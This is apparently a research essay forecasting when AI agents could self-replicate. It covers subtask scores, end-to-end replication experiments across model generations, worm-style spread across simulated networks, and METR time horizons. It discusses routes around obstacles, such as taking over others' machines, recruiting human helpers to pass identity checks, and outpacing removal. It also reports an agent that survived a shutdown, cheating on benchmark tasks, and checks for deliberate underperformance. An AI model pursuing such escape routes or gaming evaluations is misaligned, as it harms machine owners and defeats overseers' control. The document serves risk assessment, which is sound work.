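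Uncertainty also tends to make the combined date later. Suppose two stages are each equally likely to be ready in two years or in four, independently. Each has an expected wait of three years, but there is a three in four chance that at least one takes four years, so the expected wait for both is 3.5 years. Forecasters can account for this by sampling a plausible curve for every stage, finding when the whole chain reaches the required success rate, and repeating this thousands of times to get a range of dates.

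A stage without any test data needs a wide range of curves too. Leaving it out of the product means assuming that it always succeeds. The missing stage may even be the one that combines the others. For example, when AISI asked models to design plasmids, which are rings of DNA used in genetic engineering, the models could find and retrieve the necessary DNA sequences but struggled to produce a complete design, sometimes because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. Scores for retrieval alone would have made the whole task look easier than it was.

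### Why some stages improve faster

Developers can train a skill most easily when a program can check the result quickly. For example, a program can test a newly installed model server by sending it a request. If each attempt takes ten minutes, one machine can produce about a thousand results a week. Testing whether an AI can keep a copy of itself running for a month produces one result per trial. Developers can run many such trials in parallel, but each ties up a machine for the whole month, and a failure in week three may result from something that happened in week one.

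This suggests that models could quickly get better at installing a copy, even though this stage had AISI's lowest score in 2025. A low score doesn't show how fast a stage is improving. Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that scores for hazardous knowledge ranged only from 0.58 to 0.74 across the models they tested, while scores for autonomy and hacking varied much more. Their explanation is that models learn hazardous knowledge from widely available training text, but need planning and reliable execution for autonomy and hacking.

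Scores on a stage are harder to extrapolate when someone is trying to block the agents, because the task can change. A hosting company that sees agents getting through its identity check can tighten the check, and the next generation of models may then do worse than the last. Scores can also jump. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute expected later models to do much better on the identity check in its tests because companies had released better image generators since the testing. A curve fitted to the earlier failures could not have predicted such an improvement, and even a large improvement might leave agents unreliable against a stricter check.

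### Ways round a weak stage

All of this assumes that the agent has to pass the weak stage, but it may be able to avoid it. Evaluators choose the stages, and an agent that can make a working copy another way has reason to skip the ones it does badly. AISI derived its tasks from a modified fault tree, an engineering method that works backwards from an outcome to the conditions it requires. Its conclusion that an AI unable to do all the tasks probably can't replicate applies only "under the model we are considering". If the tree omits a route, an agent could fail a task the tree treats as necessary and still replicate.

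Researchers have found ways around several stages. The agents tested by Air and colleagues take over other people's machines, so they don't need to open an account or pass an identity check. Zhou and Freeman examined replication across cheap internet-connected devices such as Android TV boxes, which would avoid data centres. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. An agent built on an open-weight model can download its weights, and an agent that copies itself without weights skips the hardest part of installation. A human helper can pass the identity check for an agent.

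An agent can spread even if it persists poorly. Qu and colleagues describe agents that treat every machine as disposable and survive by copying themselves. As long as they make copies faster than others remove them, their population could grow even if most copies failed a test of whether they survive for a month.

The arithmetic is simple for two routes. Suppose an agent can obtain a machine by renting one, which works 5% of the time because of an identity check, or by another method that works 40% of the time. Once it has a machine, it has a 50% chance of installing a copy and keeping it running. With renting alone, the whole process succeeds 2.5% of the time. If the agent can try both methods and they succeed independently, it obtains a machine with probability

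$$1-(1-0.05)(1-0.40)=0.43$$

and the whole process succeeds 21.5% of the time. Doubling the success rate for renting would double the chances of an agent with no alternative, but would raise this agent's only to 23%. For this agent, a forecast based on the identity check would be following the wrong curve.

Alternative routes also bring the date forward. In the earlier example of two stages that each take two or four years, the expected wait for both was 3.5 years. If the agent needed only one of them, the expected wait would be 2.5 years.

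This is a serious objection to predicting the date of replication from its weakest stage, but it has limits. A second way of obtaining a machine doesn't make the later stages any easier. In the example, no number of such routes could raise the chance of completing the whole process above 50%. The agent also has to recognize when a route is failing and switch to another. If it tries renting first and switches after only half its failures, its chance of obtaining a machine drops from 43% to 24%.

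Each new route has its own difficulties. The Qwen models tested by Air and colleagues ran on one or two data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which ordinary computers don't have. Cheap devices are much more common, but they can run only small models, which still make mistakes when they combine the steps. Zhou and Freeman also expect a population of these models to take days to double, which gives defenders some time to respond. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, notes that AI agents have already broken into outside systems and out of their own containment, but that full escape remains hypothetical.

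### Finding the true bottleneck

To learn whether an agent can avoid a stage, an evaluator has to score the final outcome and let the agent choose its route. The evaluator should then test the same agent under three conditions: with the stage unchanged, with it already completed, and with it impossible to pass. In the two-route example, the agent would succeed 21.5% of the time normally, 50% if the evaluator provided a rented machine, and 20% if renting were impossible. The identity check therefore greatly lowers the agent's success rate, but the agent can avoid it. Installation is a true bottleneck, because making it impossible would reduce the success rate to zero.

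A test can show whether a weak stage is a true bottleneck only if it contains realistic alternatives, such as other machines on the network, hosted models and simulated people whom the agent can recruit. If the agent can obtain a machine only through a simulated rental site, the site's identity check will look like a true bottleneck even if a real agent could avoid it. The agent should also have one budget of time and money for the whole run, since an agent that spends it all on renting has none left for trying something else.

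The test must also include the obstacles. Zhou and Freeman removed some security steps from their simplified tests, according to a Reuters report published in Deccan Chronicle as *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Success in those tests can't show whether the missing steps would have stopped the agents. Uuk and colleagues found a similar gap in the two replication studies they reviewed. Neither showed sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles, including obtaining resources and evading detection.

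Sometimes an agent can do the job without replicating. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* followed an earlier experiment by the same team, in which agents could keep a service available by expanding it where it was already running. The team's later scenario adds an opponent in the form of periodic scale-downs. In a full test, a defender would also need to react to the agent's choice of route, because a route that works for the first copy may be closed by the time the tenth tries it.

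## End-to-end replication experiments across model generations

The most direct way to check a forecast built from subtask scores is to test successive model generations on the whole replication process. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published such a test in May 2026. They gave one job to three releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, and a similar job to four open-weight Qwen models.

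In each run, the researchers placed an agent in one container and told it to take control of another, copy a model and its agent software across, and start them. The target container ran a web application in which the researchers had planted one easily exploited weakness. Nobody intervened during a run, and the run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

The Claude and GPT models run on their companies' servers and can't access their own weights, so these models instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model whose files take up about 119 gigabytes. This isn't self-replication by the Fudan definition, but most of the work is the same.

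| Model | Released | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 2–18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 8–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 65–90% |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0–4% |
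| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 20–50% |

The Wilson intervals, which behave well with few runs, cover only chance variation between runs on this one target, not uncertainty about how the refused runs would have ended. That uncertainty is small for Opus 4.6, whose rate would be 72.5% if all four refused runs had failed and 82.5% if all had succeeded. GPT-5.4 refused more than half its runs, so the same two assumptions give 15% and 71%. The rise within the Claude series is therefore solid, but the gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could be mostly due to GPT-5.4's more frequent refusals.

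Some Qwen models did copy their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs it didn't refuse, and the much larger Qwen3.5-122B in 9 of 47. The Qwen agents handed the copying to a second agent and the Claude and GPT agents didn't, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. The cleanest comparison between generations is between Qwen3.5-35B, which failed in all 25 of its runs, and its same-size successor Qwen3.6-35B, which succeeded in 4 of 31.

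Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. They saved the state of a successful Qwen3.5-122B copy, started it as the attacker against a new target, and then did the same with one of its copies. The success rate fell from 19% in the first round to 9% in the second and 6% in the third. Agents gained control of the later targets more often than the first, so the decline came from later steps. All nine first-round runs that transferred the weights produced a working copy, compared with 10 of 22 in the second round and 6 of 16 in the third. Untidy installations left by the previous agent may have hindered the later copies, although the targets also differed and the numbers are small.

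In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction at the start, and it spread from a machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India. The chain had made three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes when they stopped it. This shows that such a chain is possible, but one chain isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

### Back-testing a trend

Suppose a forecaster in November 2025 had known the results for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and had extended them with the constant log-odds trend used earlier for RepliBench. The log-odds were $\ln(2/34)=-2.83$ in May and $\ln(6/31)=-1.64$ in November, a gain of 1.19 in six months. Three more months would add half as much:

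$$-1.64+\frac{1.19}{2}\approx-1.05,\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{1.05}}\approx 26\%$$

Opus 4.6 scored 81% that February. The trend would not have reached 81% until early 2027, about a year late.

Small samples don't easily explain a prediction error this large. The trend is based on only eight successes, so the prediction has a rough 95% range of 7% to 61%, but the interval for Opus 4.6's result starts at 65%. Treating each release as an equal step, instead of using dates, raises the prediction only to 39%. Counting refusals as failures lowers the prediction to 21% and the result to 72.5%.

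The stages show where the forecast failed. The table gives the share of non-refused runs that reached each point.

| Point reached | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent controls the target | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Weights are on the target | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Model server has started | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Copy answers requests | 6% | 16% | 81% |

The same method works well for the row above, starting the server, where extending the log-odds predicts 91% for Opus 4.6 and the actual rate was 94%. Nearly all of the forecast error came from the last step, getting an answer from the copy. Of the runs that started a server, Opus 4.5 completed that step in 6 of 26 and Opus 4.6 in 29 of 34.

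Air and colleagues recorded eight milestones per run. The average share of milestones reached rose smoothly across model generations, from 67% to 84% to 95%. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, this average rose 11 percentage points while the full success rate rose 65, a jump that the average alone would have hidden.

It is unclear why the last step improved so suddenly. In the two-agent Qwen runs, Air and colleagues attribute most late failures to timeouts and to agents running out of working memory. If similar limits stopped Opus 4.5 after it had started the server, a modest gain in speed or more efficient use of memory could have turned many near misses into successes.

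The GPT series would have been no easier to forecast. Its earlier scores were 0%, and the log-odds of 0% are undefined, so there was no trend to extend to the 33% reached four months later. Nor did the rate of successful weight transfers suggest a rise, since it fell from 43% of runs with GPT-5 to 26% with GPT-5.1.

One miss shows that a constant log-odds trend can be badly wrong over three months, even when the target, agent software and instructions stay the same, but it doesn't show that such forecasts usually come out too late. The GPT result is only weak confirmation, because it comes from the same target and involves the same last steps. There is also a selection problem, because a series with a dramatic jump attracts attention, and a back-test on it will naturally find that the forecast was too slow. Determining whether these forecasts usually err in one direction would require repeating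 the back-test on many tasks, including ones where progress stalled.

A forecaster could also overcorrect by extending the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 for another three months. This gives 99% by May 2026, but the forecast would depend just as heavily on a single pair of models. Widening the range of dates would be better.

### What repeated attempts add

The Claude and GPT runs used a single target, so they can't show how much success varies from machine to machine. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested the University of Toronto prototype, whose copies run on other people's computers, on a more varied network. They simulated a company network of 33 servers, workstations and smart devices, each with at least one planted weakness. In each of 15 runs, they released one agent into the network and let it spread for seven days.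 The agent used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre processor.

| Stage | Average machines per run | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Agents identify the weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Agents gain administrator control | 23.1 | 70% |
| A copy of the agent runs | 20.4 | 62% |

Press accounts give a different figure, 73.8%, which is the number of machines the agents controlled (23.1) divided by the number whose weakness they had identified (31.3). Daily Security Review's *AI Worm Exploits 73.8% of Test Enterprise Network with Free Model* treats it as a share of the whole network, while The Hacker News (2026) describes it as roughly three quarters of the machines that the worm "actively targeted". Neither description is exact. The share of the network with a running copy, which matters most for replication, is 62%.

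Single attempts did much worse than this. In 82% of attempts the agent identified the weakness, and in 44% it gained control. Once it had control, it started a copy 88% of the time. The 44% already includes the attempts that failed at identification, so one attempt on a typical machine produced a copy with a probability of about $0.44\times0.88\approx39\%$. (Multiplying all three rates would count the identification failures twice.)

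Retries account for the difference between 39% and 62%. When one agent failed on a machine, another could try it later. With one attempt per machine at a 44% success rate, the agents would have controlled 14 or 15 machines. They averaged 23, so retries added eight or nine, more than a third of the total. This estimate assumes that first attempts succeed as often as later ones, but later attempts had some advantages, such as passwords that other copies had found.

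The benefit varied enormously between machines. One fell at the first attempt in every run. Another fell only once in 54 attempts, so retrying it was almost pointless. Retries helped most in between: agents gained control of one machine in only 9 of 44 attempts, but that was enough to take it in 9 of the 15 runs. If every machine had offered a 44% chance on each of three independent attempts, the agents would have controlled 82% of the network. They controlled 70%, because failures clustered on the same machines. (The 44% gives each machine equal weight. Counting each attempt equally gives 34%, since hard machines attracted more attempts.)

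The chains of copies were longer than Palisade's, averaging about five generations per run and reaching seven in two runs. But these copies didn't include the language model. To run 15 networks at once, Guan and colleagues served the model from a shared pool of processors outside the networks, and each new copy sent its requests back through the earlier copies in its chain to the first machine.

The team tested the complete version separately on the five machines meant to have suitable processors, giving the agent administrator access at the start. The agent installed a working model server and a copy in 22 of 32 attempts (69%), and managed a copy without its own server in 30 of the 32. In the main experiment, agents had gained control of those five machines in 52% of attempts. If the two steps were independent, an agent would take control and then install a complete copy in about 36% of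 attempts.

The scaffold also contributed to the agent's success. The agent kept making errors when it tried to install its software on unfamiliar machines, so the team built tools to package and launch the copy and left the model to handle any problems. Another part of the scaffold forced the agent to drop an approach that wasn't working. Guan and colleagues argue that scaffold design limits such agents more than the model's ability does. Their experiment used only one model, so it can't fully test this claim and provides no trend across generations.

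### Weak targets and real networks

Both experiments are most open to criticism on premise 4, that success in the test carries over to real conditions. Palisade's targets each had one simple weakness and no defensive software. Breaking into the web application also revealed a login that gave control of the whole machine, which Air and colleagues admit is rare in practice. They also named the target in the instruction. Outside the test, an agent would have to find a machine that was reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model, and they think this search is probably the main bottleneck.

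They reply that hacking ability is improving independently and that their contribution is the copying that follows a break-in. The Claude results support part of this. Opus 4 already gained control in every run, so the rise from 6% to 81% came from greater success at moving and starting the model. A well-defended web application would not have made those steps much harder, so the criticism applies more to the 81% figure than to the improvement.

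The Toronto targets were more realistic. The planted weaknesses came from catalogues of flaws that real attackers use, and three had become public only after the model's training ended. Agents that could read published descriptions of those three gained control in 41 of 67 attempts. But every machine on the network was vulnerable, and Guan and colleagues say they did not measure agents' ability to find rare vulnerable machines among hardened ones.

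The Toronto attempt counts give a rough idea of how much this matters. The agents made about two attempts per machine on average, and 3.6 per run on the machine that resisted most. If only one machine in 20 had a usable weakness, the agents couldn't tell which, and they spent 3.6 attempts on each of the others, they would need about 100 attempts for every machine they controlled, compared with three in the experiment. The agents took about five days to reach half the network. At the same rate of attempts, controlling that many machines would take more than five months.

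Another objection is that replication is conspicuous. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Jeff Watkins, the chief AI officer of a consultancy, saying that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm. Moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic. Even copying Palisade's 119 gigabytes would use all of a one-gigabit-per-second connection for about 16 minutes. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) also expects the covert spread of a current model to be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change that.

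Air and colleagues answer that large transfers and new model servers are routine in organisations that work with AI, and that their agents used several transfer methods. Some agents, most often Opus 4.6, downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first machine. This is a fair answer for AI companies and research clusters, which have most of the suitable machines, but it's less convincing for an ordinary office network.

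They also point out that each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while organisations typically need 10 days to detect an intrusion. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 10 days is a median across all kinds of intrusions, and a sudden 119-gigabyte transfer may be much easier to notice than most. Neither experiment measured detection. The Toronto agents left consistent traces that defenders could look for, but Guan and colleagues deliberately gave them no way to hide and warn that a real attacker could add one.

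Nobody in either experiment was trying to remove working copies, so the results can't show whether a population would survive. Growth in the Toronto network was roughly linear at first, perhaps because all the copies in a run shared enough computing power for only about ten simultaneous requests. Reaching half the network in five days means about three new machines a day. If that pace had held while defenders found and removed each copy after two days on average, the population would have levelled off at six or seven.

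According to The Decoder, Palisade's public simulator projects what would happen if agents were as good at breaking in and copying themselves outside the laboratory as inside it. It therefore assumes premise 4 rather than testing it.

An accident in Toronto shows how strongly the outcome depends on the environment. The researchers accidentally packaged a file of administrator passwords with the agent's code. The agents found the passwords, shared them and spread much faster than usual. When the researchers tried to shut everything down after 80 hours, they missed one agent, which still had the passwords and started a second wave of replication inside the test network. They left this run out of the results. The model was the same as in the other 15 runs, so a forecast based on its ability alone would not have predicted the difference.

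Antoine Casanova-Mazet, a critic who leads innovation at a Swiss business school, told Live Science that what is "genuinely new is the trajectory". He was referring to the Claude series' rise from 6% to 81% in nine months. That rise was measured in simplified tests, as were the later results of Zhou and Freeman. The Claude results don't show whether models are getting better at hacking targets that resist. Opus 4 already gained control of the target in all 36 runs, so the tests could not show any improvement in hacking by later models.

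## Task time horizons as a route to a date

Evaluators can also measure a model by the length of the tasks it completes, rather than the share of a fixed test it passes. Task length has no upper limit, unlike a test score, and a long task already requires an agent to complete many steps in sequence. If a forecaster knew how much skilled work replication takes, they could extrapolate the trend in task length to a date without needing a rule for combining stages.

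METR introduced the 50% time horizon in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025, cited in later papers as Kwa et al.) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

### How METR measures a horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. Agents then get the same instructions, normally with six runs per task. A program scores the results, and reviewers check any run that looks like cheating.

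Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the statistics. For each model, METR fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall steadily as the logarithm of the task length rises:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

Here $t$ is the length of a task, $p$ is the chance of completing it, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ from model to model. The left side is zero when $p$ is 50%, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. METR then plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates, so a straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The fitting doesn't use the release dates, so the formula can't have created the trend.

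A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can run by itself, and agents often finish such tasks several times faster. An agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from even. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of equal length can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, which makes it harder to use horizons to predict when agents will manage a single task such as replication.

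Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at about four minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early 2026 METR's estimates had reached about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. By then METR was running out of long tasks. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours on this task suite unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people that long. In June 2026, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on how METR treated cheating. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR dropped those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

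In November 2026, METR published a new version of its task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives longer doubling times for earlier periods, at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

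### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon is now $H$ and doubles every $D$ months, the wait until it reaches a task of length $L$ is

$$\text{wait}=D\log_2\frac{L}{H}$$

If the horizon $H$ is 40 hours and the doubling time $D$ is 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 160 hours, about a month's work, after two doublings, or about seven months. The table gives the wait in months for several task lengths, counted from the release of GPT-6 Astra.

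| Length of the replication task | Doubling every 2.6 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | Already passed | Already passed | Already passed |
| 40 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 160 hours | 5 | 7 | 14 |
| 480 hours | 9 | 13 | 25 |
| 2,000 hours | 15 | 20 | 40 |

The last column uses the historical pace, and the first uses a guess at a faster one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Doubling the pace of horizon growth from that period gives a doubling time of about 2.6 months. But METR based the finding on a general index of capability, and horizons may not speed up by the same factor.

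Task length, $L$, is the weakest input, because there is no agreed figure for how many working hours replication takes. A tenfold error in $L$ shifts the date by 3.3 doublings, which is a year at the current pace and almost two years at the historical pace. For a forecaster whose best guess is 160 hours but who can't exclude 16 or 1,600, the forecast ranges from "already passed" to 19 months.

An error in $H$ shifts the date in the same way. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. METR had used expert judgment to set the lengths of 29% of the tasks because it had too few valid timings. A systematic error as large as the spread between people's times would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, which would move the forecast date by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than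 10% in every version of the analysis. The scoring of cheating matters more, since it puts GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at either 11 or 270 hours, a difference that moves the forecast date by about 16 months.

Extrapolated horizons have a reasonable short-term record. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra conceded in March that the forecast already looked much too conservative. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, the median was too low by about three quarters of a doubling, or less than three months at the current pace. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. Still, this error is much smaller than the year-long error from extrapolating the replication success rates of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. But this record only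 tests whether the horizon grew as expected, and provides no information about $L$.

### A constant failure rate

A 50% chance of success may be too little or more than enough, so a forecaster needs some way to move between levels of reliability. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple one. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially with length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

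$$P=2^{-L/H}$$

Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* offers the rationale that a task consists of a series of steps, each of which can end the attempt. This is again the product rule for independent stages, with minutes of human work in place of stages. The way the work is divided doesn't affect the overall success rate. With a horizon of 40 hours, an agent completes a one-hour piece 98.3% of the time. Its chance of completing all 100 such pieces is 18%, the same as $2^{-100/40}$ for one task of 100 hours.

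For a required success rate $q$, the longest suitable task is

$$L_q=H\,\frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. Since $\log_2 69\approx6.1$, raising success on a given task from 50% to 99% takes about six doublings, or 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling. In the earlier example of a 160-hour task, models would reach 50% after seven months, 80% after 13 and 99% after 29.

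The same formula puts the first success before the 50% date if a model makes repeated attempts. A model with a 40-hour horizon would complete a 160-hour task in one of 16 attempts on average, and in 20 independent attempts it would have a 72% chance of at least one success. The 50% date is therefore too late if the dangerous event is a single unaided replication somewhere in the world, and far too early if an operator needs every copy to succeed.

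#### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The early results fit Ord's model fairly well. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) summarises METR's 2025 findings as near-perfect success on tasks under about four minutes and less than 10% success on tasks over about four hours. In that model, an agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 95% of four-minute tasks and 6% of four-hour ones.

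Ord has since changed position. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the reason is a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who found that failure rates fall as a task proceeds. Agents therefore do better than the constant model predicts on tasks beyond their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. Hamilton added one parameter, $\kappa$:

$$P=2^{-(L/H)^{\kappa}}$$

A value of 1 gives Ord's original model, and lower values give a failure rate that falls over time. *The Half-Life Tax* reports Hamilton's estimates as about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people.

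GPT-5 fits that range. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes, which is 0.18 of the 50% horizon rather than 0.32. That ratio implies a $\kappa$ of about two thirds. Going from 50% to 99% would then take about nine doublings, or 33 months instead of 22. METR takes both horizons from the same fitted curve, so GPT-5's ratio is weak evidence by itself.

The failure rate can fall even if agents do not become more reliable as they work, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a high failure rate per minute and half have a low one. Agents fail nearly all the long tasks with the high rate, so their successes on long tasks come mostly from the other half, and success falls with length more slowly than any single rate would predict. GPT-5 always passes some two-hour tasks and always fails others, which suggests that differences between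 tasks explain at least part of Hamilton's result. Replication is one task with its own failure rate, so six doublings could still be about right for it even if nine is right for METR's tasks as a group, but a forecaster would not know whether replication belongs with the easy tasks or the hard ones.

Nobody can settle this by measuring 99% horizons directly. METR doesn't report them, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes if $\kappa$ is 1, and about four minutes if it is two thirds. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between two and 30 minutes, so success rates in that range are weak evidence of where the 99% point lies. Going from three minutes to 30 is also much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours,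 although both are the same number of doublings in the date formula.

### A check against the replication tests

The replication test by Air and colleagues included both Claude models whose horizons Cotra gives. Opus 4.5 produced a working copy in 16% of the runs it didn't refuse. Given its five-hour horizon, Ord's model implies that the task is equivalent to about 13 hours of skilled work. By the same model, GPT-5 should have succeeded about 2% of the time, which is compatible with its 0 successes in 47 attempts.

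For Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour horizon, Ord's model predicts 47%, and the flatter curve with $\kappa$ at two thirds predicts 36%. The actual rate was 81%. Both predictions are closer to the actual rate than the 26% from extending the earlier success rates, but they use Opus 4.6's own horizon, which a forecaster would not have had in advance. A true horizon of about 42 hours would explain the result under Ord's model, and METR's interval includes that value. These models may also be better at installing software than at METR's average task.

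The simplified process takes thirteen hours, and current time horizons are well past that. It would take longer if the agent had to find its own machine and keep it, but this experiment gives no way to estimate how much longer.

### AISI's trends and other domains

AISI independently found that the best models' success rate on software tasks of at least an hour rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% by mid-2025. The doubling time this implies, and therefore the forecast, depends heavily on the shape of the success curve. Under Ord's model, going from 5% to 40% takes 1.7 doublings of the time horizon, or about a year each. With $\kappa$ at two thirds it takes 2.6 doublings, and on METR's own curve, with the slope it had for GPT-5, it takes 4.5, or about four and a half months each.

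AISI's cyber results don't need this conversion because AISI estimated 50% time horizons for them. These horizons rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI first estimated a doubling time of eight months, which it described as an upper bound, and later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The task lengths are experts' estimates rather than measured times, so, as in METR's data, the growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves.

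AISI cites METR's work on mathematics, competitive programming and operating a computer by sight, which found that time horizons grow exponentially in these domains too, but at different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. This matters for replication because it requires work in several domains. An agent might have a horizon of 40 hours for installing software but only 24 minutes for dealing with payment systems and account checks. If both doubled every 3.6 months, the second would take about two years to reach 40 hours. The software horizon alone would not show that lag, just as an average subtask score does not show a weak stage.

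### Horizons in METR's risk assessments

METR has used its capability measurements to judge whether a model could escape control. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes METR's pre-release assessment of GPT-5 as a big step forward in judging whether new or near-future models pose a risk of catastrophic loss of control. A short measured time horizon is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could, so METR had an AI review GPT-5's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating, but it helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the measurements weren't misleading.

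GPT-5's estimated chance of replicating depends heavily on the tail of the curve used to extrapolate from its time horizon. Suppose replication takes 40 hours of skilled work. Ord's original model gives GPT-5 a chance of about one in 190,000. With $\kappa$ at two thirds the chance is about 1%, and on METR's fitted curve it is about 9%. An evaluator could dismiss the risk at one in 190,000 but would expect a success within a dozen or so attempts at 9%. Little data supports any of the three curves at 17 times the horizon.

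METR made two recent assessments under agreements that covered AI research, not replication. In September 2026, METR (2026) used five tasks to judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research and development at Anthropic. In its November 2026 summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, METR called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate such research. These assessments bear on the replication date mainly through the doubling time $D$, which would shorten if models sped up AI research.

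### From clean tasks to an adversary

METR's horizon tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score them. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. The November update includes some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models are improving at this, however, from what METR calls "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" with Opus 5.5.

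In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI to calculate 80% time horizons for real work. These are 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmark-based estimates for the same models. At 3.6 months per doubling, a gap of that size would delay the forecast date by about a year and a half. Naam also finds that the gap is widening. If so, adding a fixed delay would not be enough.

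The comparison has two weaknesses. Naam reconstructs the benchmark horizons from a general capability index, and some tasks that employees hand to an AI may be impossible. If more than a fifth were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon, however capable. But the general finding doesn't depend on Naam's method. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

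Success at installing a copy is easier to judge than success at office work, because the copy either runs or doesn't and needn't satisfy an employer. A 33-fold discount is therefore probably much too large for installation. Other parts of replication are closer to the judgment tasks, such as deciding which host is least likely to notice or whether a source of income is worth pursuing, and the agent may not learn for weeks that it chose badly.

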